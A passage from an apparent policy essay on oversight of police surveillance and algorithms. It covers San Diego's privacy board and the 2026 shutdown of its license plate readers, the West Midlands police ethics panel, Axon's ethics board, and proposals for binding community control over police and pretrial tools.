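An oversight board also needs enough members to meet. The board held no meetings between May and September 2024. In July, the San Diego City Council's *City Council Makes Appointments and Reappointments to the Privacy Advisory Board* (2024) announced five appointments so that the board could meet again. During the gap, the police used the ordinance's emergency clause to switch on streetlight cameras at 14 places in Hillcrest before the Pride festival and at nine places downtown before Comic-Con, a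 large annual convention.

The clause covers emergencies that involve a danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage, and lets city staff judge in good faith whether one exists. Both events are scheduled months ahead, which leaves time for an ordinary request, though police may have had a specific reason to fear an attack. If a large crowd counts as an emergency, police can use the clause several times a year.

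### From renewal to shutdown

The yearly review gave opponents of the plate readers another chance to object. At a board meeting in October 2025, one resident after another urged members to recommend ending use of the readers. Several feared that federal immigration agents would get the data, according to minutes from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025).

An early draft of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's advice recommended that the Council approve the readers on condition that the police made certain changes. The version adopted on November 5, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), recommended that the city stop using them until the police had made the changes. Members approved it unanimously after a long discussion, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The two versions set similar conditions but differed in whom a delay would hurt, because under the draft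 the cameras could have kept running while the police worked on the changes.

The board wanted four things before the readers could continue:

- a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and had not shared data or suffered breaches beyond those already reported
- regular checks on Flock by someone qualified in cybersecurity
- a full summary of residents' complaints, with a reply to each concern
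- written rules on which tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department

According to the memo, the board wanted a signed statement from Flock because the city had no practical way to confirm for itself that nobody else had looked at the data. Flock stores the data on Amazon's servers, and the access logs probably cover only San Diego's part of the system. Flock supplied an outside security audit, but it left out the section on privacy, and nobody at the city appeared to be reading such audits. A signed statement is weak evidence, since a company that broke the rules might also sign one, but it would make Flock easier to hold responsible.

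KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that a week later, the Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to ignore the recommendation. In December the full Council considered 54 police technologies in one meeting that lasted almost six hours. Hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the license plate readers. The Council approved 52 of the technologies unanimously and split over the other two.

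| Council vote | Licence-plate readers | Streetlight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Approved, 6–3 | Approved, 7–2 |
| December 2025 | Approved, 5–3 | Approved, 6–2 |
| November 2026 | Ended, 7–0 | Ended, 5–2 |

Support for the license plate readers collapsed in the autumn of 2026. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn withdrew his in October, and on October 21 a Council committee voted unanimously to stop using the readers. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026) shows a 16-year-old speaking to the committee in a headpiece made to look like a Flock camera. Police Chief Scott Wahl was still explaining the system's safeguards on November 9, in an interview for Aarons's *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers* (2026).

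Within days, the release of an internal affairs report brought new calls to suspend the programme, according to *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers* (Letoi, 2026). Investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) also describes the case as possible misuse by the officer, but the department said that its own investigators had used the readers in six misconduct inquiries and that its policy allowed this.

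Councilmembers Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, who had voted for the readers in 2025 along with Whitburn, then withdrew their support too. The Council president moved up the annual review from December, and on November 16 the Council ended the police department's authority to use the readers and the streetlight cameras. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The city kept records that police had already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest.

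### What the board contributed and what pressure did

The board's advice alone can't explain the result, because the Council had approved the readers in 2023 and 2025 despite the board's opposition. The members who changed sides did so after months of protest, a national backlash against Flock and, in two cases, the internal affairs report. In December 2025, Campillo said that abolishing the readers would be "short-sighted" and that San Diego had one of the strongest policies on their use. Eleven months later, he said the investigation "calls the entire program into question".

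The board also didn't predict the problem that changed those two votes. Its memo focused on the vendor and on outsiders who might get the data, but the scandal was about the police department's own searches. A use policy can permit a search that residents would find outrageous, and a board that checks whether police follow the policy might not notice.

The board created a public record, made the police revise their annual report, and gave residents regular meetings at which to raise objections. The coalition used these meetings again in April 2026, when it brought documents to support its concerns about the latest police report, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). A council member who wanted to oppose the license plate readers could also cite the board's unanimous finding that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance. It is hard to know how much the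 finding mattered, because the coalition was making many of the same arguments.

The ordinance probably mattered more than the board, because it required the Council to vote on the readers every year. Without that vote, opponents would have had to persuade someone to reopen a contract that was already running. In Los Angeles, opponents of the plate-reader trial had a majority but needed two-thirds. In San Diego, a simple majority could end the programme, subject to the mayor's veto. Three members had opposed the readers in 2025, and three more changed sides, making six of nine, or two-thirds, which was enough to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria, who supported the readers, announced that he would not use his veto.

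The result is a victory for organised residents, but it's less clear whom they represented. Speakers at a six-hour hearing choose themselves, and have the time and confidence to attend. The police say the readers helped recover 440 stolen vehicles, but few of the owners are likely to have spoken in favour of the cameras at the hearing. On the other side, an immigrant who fears deportation may not want to give a name at a public meeting. Groups such as PANA can speak for some of these people, though the groups' members may have different views from the people they help.

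It is also uncomfortable that immigrant groups had described their fears for years, yet Campillo and von Wilpert shifted their positions only when police used the readers on an officer and a domestic violence victim. A process can reach the outcome an affected community wants without giving much weight to the community's reasons. Without the scandal, Whitburn's switch would have brought the number of firm opponents on the nine-member Council to four, one short of a majority.

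### Objections about delay and safety

Police and city officials complain that review takes too long. By early 2024, only one technology, the streetlight cameras and plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). At that pace, the board would need 200 years to review 300 technologies one at a time.

Advocates reply that the city caused much of the delay by not producing a full list of its technologies and by leaving a board seat empty. The reviews also became much faster. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) for July 9 lists 24 technologies still to review, two months before the final deadline. The narrower definition probably explains much of that progress.

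But faster review may not be better. The 54 technologies in the December 2025 meeting averaged less than seven minutes each, including public comment, and the plate readers took up much of that time. A more useful reform would sort tools by risk, with a short form for key cards and a full hearing for a searchable record of every driver's movements. The guide partly does this by having the board rank existing technologies by potential impact. The 90-day limit also prevents the board from blocking a tool by failing to act, and the emergency clause covers cases that cannot wait.

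The safety objection is more serious. San Diego's police credit license plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and more than 420 arrests, and with recovering $5.8 million in stolen property. They also say vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024, the year the readers arrived. Every council member at the December 2025 meeting, including those who voted against the readers, accepted that they were effective.

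These figures don't show how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. In its memo, the board noted that the readers had assisted in 11 homicide cases and asked how many homicides the city has in a year. The readers would look essential if the total were 12 and useful if it were 50. The fall in vehicle theft also needs a comparison with similar cities that had no new readers, where thefts may have been falling too.

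San Diego could now test whether the readers worked by keeping careful records. If police recover a smaller share of stolen cars after the shutdown, while the share stays steady in comparable cities, that would be evidence that the readers had helped. If nothing changes, police will find it harder to argue for bringing them back. Even if the benefit is clear, residents would still have to decide whether it justified recording where everyone drives.

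### San Francisco, DeKalb County and Anchorage

San Francisco has moved in the opposite direction from San Diego. Its 2019 ordinance was among the strictest in the country and banned city departments from using face recognition. But in March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. *How San Francisco Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) traces the wider change. In September 2026 the city decided to keep its license plate readers. Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) argue in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* that the readers still endanger residents' privacy and civil liberties.

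San Francisco voters loosened the city's rules on police technology by passing Proposition E, which suggests that more public participation may not lead to less surveillance. A city-wide vote gives residents far more power than an advisory board does. But the people police watch most are a minority, so even a fair vote may have left them less protected.

DeKalb County, Georgia, has decided against creating an independent board. *DeKalb Rejects Independent Surveillance Oversight Board* (2026), a report by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns on plate readers, cites the local station Fox 5 Atlanta for the decision. County commissioners will continue to oversee tools that they or their predecessors approved. San Diego's experience suggests that an advisory board might not have stopped any of those tools, but it could have asked questions that commissioners have little reason to ask.

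In the same month, by contrast, the assembly in Anchorage, Alaska, approved new reporting and oversight rules for police technology (Hughes, 2026, *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*). The ordinance covers drones and plate readers, and explicitly names AI programs. Naming AI may turn out to be important, because older ordinances can fail to cover AI built into a tool.

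### Whether the laws reach algorithms

Software that analyses camera images is easier to overlook as surveillance than the camera itself. In a 2019 study of how Seattle applied its ordinance, Young, Katell and Krafft found that city staff did not regard any of the technologies on the city's surveillance list as algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognise faces. The staff thought mainly about what data a tool collected and how that affected privacy.

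A review of that kind can miss most of the ways police AI becomes unfair. It might establish that a face recognition system deletes photographs after 30 days, but not whether the system produces more false matches for Black women. San Diego's impact report is more likely to reveal unfairness, because departments must describe any scores a tool produces and the "logic or algorithm used". But this helps only if the tool is reviewed. The city's reasoning about Flock Nova could also apply to a program that rates officers' respect from body-camera footage, because the program would collect no new data. Residents might then have no vote on a tool that could affect how police treat them.

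Katell, Young and other researchers tried to help residents notice algorithms and ask about them. Katell, Young and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, describe three parts:

- a flowchart that helps a user work out whether a government technology contains an algorithm and what the algorithm does
- a list of questions to put to officials about a tool's social effects, accuracy, security and use
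- an online demonstration of how face recognition can go wrong

In their example, a plate reader at first looks like a simple camera, but the flowchart leads a user to the software that reads the characters and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. The user can then ask how it fails. Some readers do not recognise which state issued a plate, so police might stop a driver from Arizona because a wanted car from Pennsylvania has a similar number. The questions also cover harm from a reader that works perfectly. If the list includes people with unpaid parking tickets, and poverty in the city differs by race, accurate matches will still affect some racial groups more than others.

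The researchers originally designed the toolkit for government staff, but a civil rights organisation persuaded them to design it for community organisers instead, so that residents could use it when a city invites comments on a proposed technology. The organisation's member groups also asked to take part throughout, whereas the researchers had planned to consult people mainly near the end. In July 2019, participants asked for less technical language, and the questions shifted from machine learning towards practical matters, such as whether the people who operate a system know how accurate it is. In August, three panels of people from communities harmed by surveillance asked for a shorter version with more about those harms.

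Participants in this project changed who the tool was for, which few of the projects in earlier reviews allowed. Katell and colleagues describe how they made the toolkit but do not test whether it changed any city's decision. A good question also has limited value if the police can decline to answer it, as they did in San Diego.

Katell and colleagues acknowledge problems with their design. Data scientists wanted precise descriptions of the algorithms, which community members found overwhelming. The face recognition demonstration compares photographs of celebrities and shows that similarity scores vary with skin tone. This could suggest that a more accurate system would be acceptable. Some participants thought accurate face recognition would be worse, so the researchers added quotations and case studies to make that point.

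They also warn that a formal review can benefit people who already have influence. Environmental reviews in the United States were meant to protect the public, but residents of wealthy neighbourhoods have used them to block new housing. Similarly, residents of a rich district could fill surveillance hearings and keep plate readers off their own streets, and the police may then put the plate readers in a poorer district where fewer people can attend. Katell and colleagues suggest an independent review of benefits as well as risks. A city could also require the police to publish a map of the cameras by district before each annual vote, so that council members could see which neighbourhoods would be watched.

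## Ethics committees set up by police forces and companies

Some police forces and technology companies set up their own ethics committees. The force or company usually helps choose the members, controls much of what they see and can ignore their advice. But members may see a tool before it is finished, along with test results that outsiders rarely get. A committee in the West Midlands of England saw accuracy figures for a model that predicted violent crime, and objected before the police used it. By contrast, San Diego's privacy board, which was created by a local law, could not find out which company would run the city's license plate readers.

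### How the West Midlands committee works

West Midlands Police started a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build software from its own records. In 2019 the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set up a committee to advise on the lab's work. It was the first of its kind in British policing. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, describe how it operates:

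| Feature | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Members | Academics in fields such as law, computer science and philosophy; lay members; representatives of the police and the commissioner |
| Chair | Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University whom the commissioner's office appointed |
| Meetings | Every three months, in private |
| Published papers | Minutes and most documents, except sensitive material |
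| Possible advice | Approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, reject it, or ask for more information; for a tool already in use, continue or change course |
| Final decision | The chief constable or the commissioner |

The committee has no budget or powers of its own. By July 2024 it had met 20 times. The lab's projects include tools to find crime hotspots, study criminal networks, analyse incidents related to mental health and predict who will offend.

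Oswald led this study of her own committee, and Paterson-Young was a member by December 2024. According to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, other researchers did the interviews and analysis. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees were committee members, police or lab staff, so the study is better evidence of how insiders see the committee than of its effect on policing. The other ten represented community groups and had no part in the committee's work.

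### One prediction model, 2019 to 2024

In April 2019 the committee discussed a model for offender managers, who work with repeat offenders to prevent further crimes. The model estimates the probability that a known offender will commit a high-harm crime in the next two years. A separate harm score reflects how recent, frequent and serious the person's past crimes are, along with drug misuse and police intelligence.

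Members asked whether any of the model's inputs could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly, as an address sometimes can. The lab tested the inputs and reported that they could not. Because of the committee's concerns, the lab also removed records of searches in which officers had found nothing. Police search some groups far more than others, so those records could have counted against people for being searched. A police interviewee said that removing potentially biased data had not made the model less accurate.

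The lab later evaluated the model's predictions from September 2021 to April 2022. Oswald and colleagues report an accuracy of 92%, which sounds impressive. The published rates imply roughly these results for every 1,000 offenders:

| | Moved to high-harm crime | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged them | 41 | 66 |
| Model did not flag them | 13 | 880 |

Software that flagged nobody would have been correct for 946 of the 1,000 people (95%). Only 41 of the 107 flags (38%) were right, which matters more to someone the police might visit because of a flag. That percentage had fallen since the first tests, but the minutes record no comment on this from the committee, which by then included statisticians and data scientists. The damage may have been small, because offender managers seldom used the prediction.

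In its evaluation, the lab also recommended adding data on people whom police had suspected but not charged, arguing that offender managers already used this information and that it would help them intervene earlier. Committee members worried that this could undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people flagged. A man wrongly suspected of several burglaries, for example, could get a higher harm score without being charged with any of them. In June 2024 the committee asked for assurances about people whom the system might flag on suspicion alone. The two sides were still discussing the issue when the study came out that September.

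### Projects stopped and projects lost from view

The committee had its clearest effect on Most Serious Violence, part of a national programme funded by the Home Office. The project tried to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. A police interviewee recalled that when the committee was offered predictions that were 54% accurate, members repeatedly answered that this was not good enough. A coding error had inflated that figure, and the true accuracy later turned out to be much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

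Some of the committee's influence does not appear in its minutes. Lab staff said they warned colleagues about proposals they would not want to defend in front of the committee. One police interviewee thought the lab deferred too much, and complained that finished tools sat unused while the lab waited for permission it did not need.

But members often did not know what happened to their advice. No public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed it, and the committee rarely reviewed tools again once officers were using them. One member saw a "tiny chance" that projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. The lab complained that advice could consist of one of the standard options with no reasons given.

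### Three tools in one morning

The committee's meeting on December 4, 2024 shows how detailed the information it receives is and how late that information can arrive. The table is based on the minutes, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2025).

| Tool | Purpose | Scheduled time | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andi-Esra | Talks to people who call 101, the police non-emergency number, and directs their calls | 40 minutes | Proceed with minor changes: tell callers they are talking to software, and compare how many hang up with the figure for the old system |
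| Video analytics | Searches CCTV footage for objects such as red cars | 35 minutes | Proceed with minor changes: use it only for serious crime, and define serious crime clearly |
| Stalking algorithm | Estimates who is likely to commit or suffer serious harm after a case of stalking or harassment | 30 minutes | Return after a structured evaluation |

Half an hour is short for a model that might affect which victims get help first, but it is several times as long as San Diego's City Council spent on the average technology in its December 2025 review. Members also heard figures that a public hearing might never produce. When the stalking algorithm flagged someone, it was right 54% of the time. Video analytics software processed 24 hours of footage in 26 minutes, and an officer then needed 35 minutes to review the results. A person took seven days to go through the same footage and missed two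 sightings that the software found.

Andi-Esra had already been on trial for 12 months, and the police planned to use a new version for every 101 call that same month. Nobody had formally assessed its performance or practised the emergency procedure for sending all calls to human operators. A police presenter said it was "fairly obvious" to callers that they were talking to a chatbot. Members feared that it would misunderstand strong accents, and that vulnerable callers would have to tell a distressing story twice.

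The force did respond. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* states that Andi-Esra now makes clear to callers that it is not a person, and that redesigns let callers bypass it to reach a person. But the annual report does not compare how many callers hang up now with how many did under the old system. The presenter had told the committee that this would be impossible because nobody was collecting data on the old system. If members had asked before the trial began, the police could have collected it. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a British case study, had already observed that ethics committees often consider projects after forces have invested much time and money in them.

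At the same meeting, Assistant Chief Constable Matt Welsted presented plans to rename the committee a panel, because "committee" suggested that it made decisions. One member objected that the proposed name, Ethics Panel, would hide its focus on data. The final name includes both "data" and "technology", so the objection seems to have worked. Another member wanted the chair to be able to take concerns about ignored advice to the commissioner, the chief constable or the force's internal auditors. The annual report could have listed such cases, but it describes only advice that the police accepted or were still considering.

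### Experts and local people

The original rules called for members who lived in the West Midlands as well as specialists in data science and human rights. But someone could live in the region without belonging to a community that police often stop or search. One member told Oswald and colleagues that the committee had once been more diverse and had struggled to recruit, and admitted that some of this effort would be about "being perceived to be doing the right thing".

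Community representatives generally did not know the committee existed. When an interviewer mentioned that its minutes were online, one replied, "I'd be surprised if you'd spoken to anybody who's read those." Several already volunteered on panels that review stop-and-search recordings, where they could see what their time achieved. Another representative resented public bodies for expecting residents to volunteer for work that paid staff used to do.

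Some representatives feared they knew too little about AI to contribute. Lab staff and committee members disagreed, saying they wanted representatives for their knowledge of local life. Both views could be right. A resident doesn't need to understand the software to describe what it is like when police knock on the door because of a prediction, but may still struggle to interrupt a discussion of error rates. Oswald and colleagues cite research on ethics committees in medical science, where community members can feel outnumbered by experts.

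The experts helped communities that did not know about them by asking whether the offender model's inputs revealed ethnicity, which residents would have had difficulty testing. But the people the model scored had not chosen these experts, and no community could replace them if they stopped asking such questions. The panel seems to recognise this problem. In advice on hotspot patrols, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel Recommendations* (2025) record that several members wanted much more community involvement.

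### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the company that makes Tasers and Draft One, started an AI ethics board in 2018. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* describes the board's 11 members at the time of its first report as experts in AI, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy. The list does not include a seat reserved for someone police had stopped or arrested.

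In a letter that EFF (2018) published, civil rights groups urged the board to declare from the start that some products were unethical under any circumstances, above all body cameras that recognise faces in real time. After a year of work, the board advised Axon not to develop products that match faces to identities, and Axon agreed. According to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough for body cameras and was particularly concerned about unequal performance across races and genders.

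The advice kept the feature out of Axon's cameras when its errors were a serious problem. But the board objected mainly that the software was unreliable, and that objection loses force as the software improves. The letter's objection to police identifying everyone they pass was stronger because it applies even to software that makes no mistakes.

Three years later, the board considered Project ION, a Taser that Axon could attach to a drone or robot. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a pilot programme. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. According to the Policing Project, Axon announced about a week later that it would develop the weapon for schools and other possible sites of mass shootings, a use the board had never evaluated. Chief executive Rick Smith compared the drones to sprinklers that put out a fire before it spreads, according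 to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they wrote that they had influenced some of Axon's decisions "for a time" and accused the company of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Smith argued that the idea of a Taser drone belonged in the public conversation about school safety, but Axon halted the plan (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

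The resignations and the public outcry stopped Axon, at least temporarily, after the vote had failed to. Members of a company's ethics board have leverage when they threaten to resign because the company benefits from their reputations. But they can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see unfinished products. The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones.

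Axon also set up a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It launched Draft One in 2024, two years after the nine board members left. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the kind of product the old board had advised against. An organization that chooses its own advisers can replace them and reconsider promises it made to earlier ones.

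### British panels in 2026

More British forces are getting their own panels. In October 2025 the Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner began recruiting for one that would review AI before the police use it and scrutinise live face recognition. Under the draft terms, members would also help the police and the commissioner with public communications and "challenge misinformation". This could give residents better information, but a resident who hears a member defend face recognition may reasonably wonder how hard that member questioned it in private. That makes it an awkward task for a panel meant to judge the police independently.

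In August 2026 the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner invited applications for the county's first AI ethics panel. The advertisement sought "a diverse group of professionals" and listed community and public interest perspectives among the areas of expertise. A retired lawyer who advises a local charity would fit that description more easily than a teenager whom police often search. The panel is advisory, but the commissioner's office plans to record its feedback and monitor any resulting action, which could prevent some of the problems in the West Midlands. Members can also help revise the draft terms before the commissioner formally establishes the panel. Elworthy (2026) reported on the panel in November, in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, amid concerns about transparency and fairness.

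At the national level, the Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group* (2025) sets out the terms for a working group linked to the department's Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee. That committee can examine scientific services for the police at the Home Office's request or on its own initiative. The second power is valuable because officials may not ask about a tool they would prefer to keep quiet. But the Home Office also introduces such tools itself, so the national committee, like the local ones, has the difficulty of advising the body whose work it reviews.

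National review will matter more if the government buys more police AI centrally. In June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre to develop, test and spread AI across forces in England and Wales (Walker-Smith, *PoliceAI*, 2026). The government also plans to buy technology through a new National Police Service, partly for "more rapid deployment" (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). The parliamentary committee opened that inquiry on November 25 to examine whether police technology delivers the benefits that forces expect.

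Central buying could improve ethical review, because one well-funded team could test a tool more thoroughly than dozens of volunteer panels that each have a morning to discuss it. Central buying would also leave local panels with fewer decisions to influence. Bedfordshire's panel could still advise its force on where to use a national face recognition system, but someone else would already have chosen the supplier, and perhaps the match threshold. To affect those choices, residents need a place in the national review before the government signs the contract.

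## Proposals to give affected communities binding power

Police forces can ignore their ethics panels, and city councils can overrule their privacy boards. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe thinks better advice won't solve this. She wants affected communities to control the algorithms that courts and police use on them, and proposes commissions with binding power to approve, change or stop a tool. Officials could not set aside the commissions' decisions. People with direct experience of the criminal justice system would sit on the commissions.

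### Okidegbe's argument

Okidegbe's main example is the pretrial algorithm, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if a judge grants release before trial. Okidegbe (2022), in *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?*, argues that officials often buy, build and oversee these tools without input from the racially marginalised communities most affected by them. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Jessica Eaglin divides the problem into three parts:

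1. Developers leave these communities out when they design the tool, which makes a harmful design more likely.
2. Courts adopt the tool just as residents' own campaigns against cash bail are spreading, so residents lose influence they had begun to gain.
3. Detention costs people money, family ties and political influence, so communities that lose many members to jail find it harder to change the rules that put them there.

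Governments commonly involve communities through focus groups, public hearings or appointed citizen boards. Okidegbe objects that these let people comment on a tool but leave officials to decide whether to adopt it. A hearing can also serve as participation-washing if officials ignore the advice they receive there.

In her 2020 talk, Okidegbe's alternative was a commission of technical experts and community members, who might be former prisoners or victims of crime. It would write the formula for any algorithm in the criminal justice system. The 2022 article proposes local bail reform commissions with wider powers, which would make the key decisions about adopting, using and overseeing pretrial algorithms. Eaglin explains that the community members would be Black people with a direct connection to incarceration or crime, and that the commissions' rules would have to stop the experts from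 dominating them.

The 2020 design also includes a "harm reduction component", a set of factors that count against detaining someone. Community members would control it. One factor might be that the defendant is the main carer of a child.

Control over one part of a scoring formula gives community members little power unless they also have a say over the threshold. Suppose a tool scores defendants from 0 to 10 and recommends a detention hearing at 7 or above. A mother with a young child scores 8. If the community members decide that being the main carer subtracts two points, she drops to 6 and avoids the hearing. But if the experts control the threshold, they can lower it to 6 and cancel the effect of that change.

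In a later article, *To Democratize Algorithms*, Okidegbe argues that public deliberation is too narrow a remedy. Many governments now publish information about their algorithms and invite debate. She thinks this misses the main problem, which is that oppressed groups lack power, and that open debate can build trust in a tool that keeps them powerless. She wants a long-term effort to equalise political power and, in the meantime, processes that let these groups resist harmful tools. Lack of power is a more convincing diagnosis than lack of consultation, at least where officials have heard the objections and gone ahead anyway. But it offers less guidance to a city that must decide this year whether to buy a risk-scoring tool.

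### Judging a reform by who gains power

Most police reforms aim either at results, such as less violent crime or less excessive force, or at public trust. In *Police Reform Through a Power Lens*, Simonson (2021) proposes also judging reforms by whether they shift power to the people policing has harmed most. She gives three reasons. Policing has helped to deny these people political power, so returning some of it is a form of repair. The state should not keep historically oppressed groups in an inferior position. And in a democracy, people under the control of armed officials need a way to challenge them.

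A risk score that cut the jail population by 10% and won residents' trust would pass the usual tests but fail Simonson's if the people it scored could not change or end it. That power should matter even to someone who cares mainly about the number of people in jail, because without it a new administration could lower the threshold and undo the reduction.

Rahman and Simonson (2020), in *The Institutional Design of Community Control*, ask three questions about any body that claims to give control to a community. Does it decide or only advise? Who sits on it, and do they depend on the officials they oversee? Does it act early, when most options are still open, or late? The table applies these questions to two rival 2016 plans for police oversight in Chicago and to three bodies that deal with technology.

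| Body | Authority | Members | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists' plan for Chicago, which lost | Makes police rules and imposes discipline | Independent of police and city leaders | Before and after misconduct |
| Mayor's plan for Chicago, which won | Investigates and recommends | Independent in principle, with no safeguards in the law | Mostly after misconduct |
| Okidegbe's bail commission, a proposal | Decides on adoption, use and oversight | People from the most affected communities, with experts | Before adoption and throughout |
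| San Diego's privacy board | Advises | Volunteers whose appointments go through the City Council | Before adoption and every year |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing commission | Designs and adopts a risk score | Officials such as a state senator | After a law had required a score |

Rahman and Simonson suggest that politicians may give residents real power over small matters or an advisory role in large ones, but resist giving them real power over large ones. They draw on fights over property development as well as policing. In Oakland, a coalition of community and labour groups won seven of 11 seats on a body that monitors hiring at one former army base. Detroit passed a rule for large developments across the city, but the residents' councils it created mostly advise.

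A city might make the same trade-off with police AI by letting residents either veto a single face recognition trial or comment on every tool. The veto would be more useful if the decision on that trial set a precedent for later purchases. Otherwise, the police could drop the vetoed product and buy another.

### Objections to community control

One worry is that ordinary people would make punishment harsher. Risk scores appealed to some reformers because they seemed to offer protection from "penal populism", the pressure on politicians to be tough on crime. Okidegbe's design guards against harsher punishment partly through its choice of members and partly through the harm reduction component, which can count only in favour of release. The rest of the formula has no such protection. A commissioner whose brother was murdered may want more people detained, even if she knows the system well.

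Heavily policed communities don't all want less policing, either. Robson (2024) notes that many people whom outsiders assume to oppose mass incarceration value the police as their only protection, however flawed, from a dangerous environment. Okidegbe accepts that shifting power may not change outcomes but thinks it matters anyway. That reply will satisfy people who believe residents have a right to decide, but not those who support the commission only because they expect it to reduce detention. They have reason to want limits on what the commission can do.

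These disagreements also make it hard for any one body to speak for a community. Rahman and Simonson don't claim any structure is ideal, but they show that it matters how members are chosen. Elections would give commissioners a mandate, though people barred from voting because of a conviction could not take part. A lottery would avoid that problem and stop officials from picking their friends, but nobody could vote a bad commissioner out. A commission could combine the two methods and publish its members' dissents, so that officials could not present a 5–4 vote as the voice of the community.

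Members can also come under the influence of the officials or companies they oversee. In some property deals, groups that claimed to represent residents took money from the developer. Rahman and Simonson therefore ask whether members serve fixed terms or only as long as an administrator wants them.

Oakland's police commission excludes current and former police officers, and the law calls for a selection process that represents the communities with the most police contact. But the law also requires a criminal record check. Activists tried to remove it and wanted to give priority to people with records, while the president of the police union wrote an article attacking the idea of "recruiting felons". The two sides disagree about what counts as relevant experience. A record check excludes some people who might misuse the job, but could do so at the expense of losing the people whose experience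 the commission most needs.

Eaglin's Jotwell review describes two more objections. Algorithm designers may complain that the commission would make tools less accurate, and judges may refuse to use a formula that community members wrote. Displaying a tool's estimate of risk separately from the harm that detention would cause could answer the first objection. The second is harder to answer. The Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed ignored a score written by a state commission, so binding power over a tool may have little effect on the people who use it.

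Eaglin treats all this resistance as support for Okidegbe's argument. She reasons that if so many people would reject a democratic algorithm, algorithms are incompatible with racial justice, and reformers should find other ways to reduce incarceration. But resistance alone doesn't prove her point, because a judge might reject a particular commission because its formula was bad.

### The case for refusal

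*Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argues for refusing police technology instead of improving it. The coalition, a community group that wants to abolish the police, formed in Los Angeles's Skid Row in 2011. It argues that reforms and advisory boards help police keep their tools. For example, the LAPD hired the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University, to consult the public on body-camera rules in 2017. The Policing Project took funding from Axon, and the LAPD later paid Axon $36 million for cameras and related services. The department might have bought the cameras anyway, but the consultation made the purchase easier to defend.

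The coalition also objects to surveillance ordinances. It obtained emails showing that Brian Hofer, who campaigns for such laws, told the LAPD that no proposal had been permanently rejected under his model. San Diego's decision to stop using its license plate readers in November 2026 weakens this objection, although the cameras had been running for years by then.

In her 2020 talk, Okidegbe replied that resistance alone was unlikely to get rid of algorithms, and that communities which only resist have no influence over the tools that remain in use. A commission that could reject a tool would meet part of the coalition's objection. But if it approved one, opponents would find its decision much harder to attack than a police chief's. Whether the commission is worth that risk depends on how likely campaigners are to stop the tool without it, and the coalition has had some success.

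### How LASER and PredPol ended

Operation LASER, which the LAPD began in 2011, sent officers to places with a history of gun crime and kept lists of "chronic offenders". Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) explains how the lists worked. Under the original rules, analysts gave a person:

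- five points for gang membership
- five points for being on parole or probation
- five points for an earlier arrest with a handgun
- five points for a violent crime on the person's record
- one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on that area's list. A gang member on probation for a non-violent offence would score 11 after one "quality contact" with police, more than the 10 for someone whose only points came from a handgun arrest and a violent crime. The department never defined a quality contact in writing, but staff told the inspector general that it meant an interview card indicating that a gun was involved.

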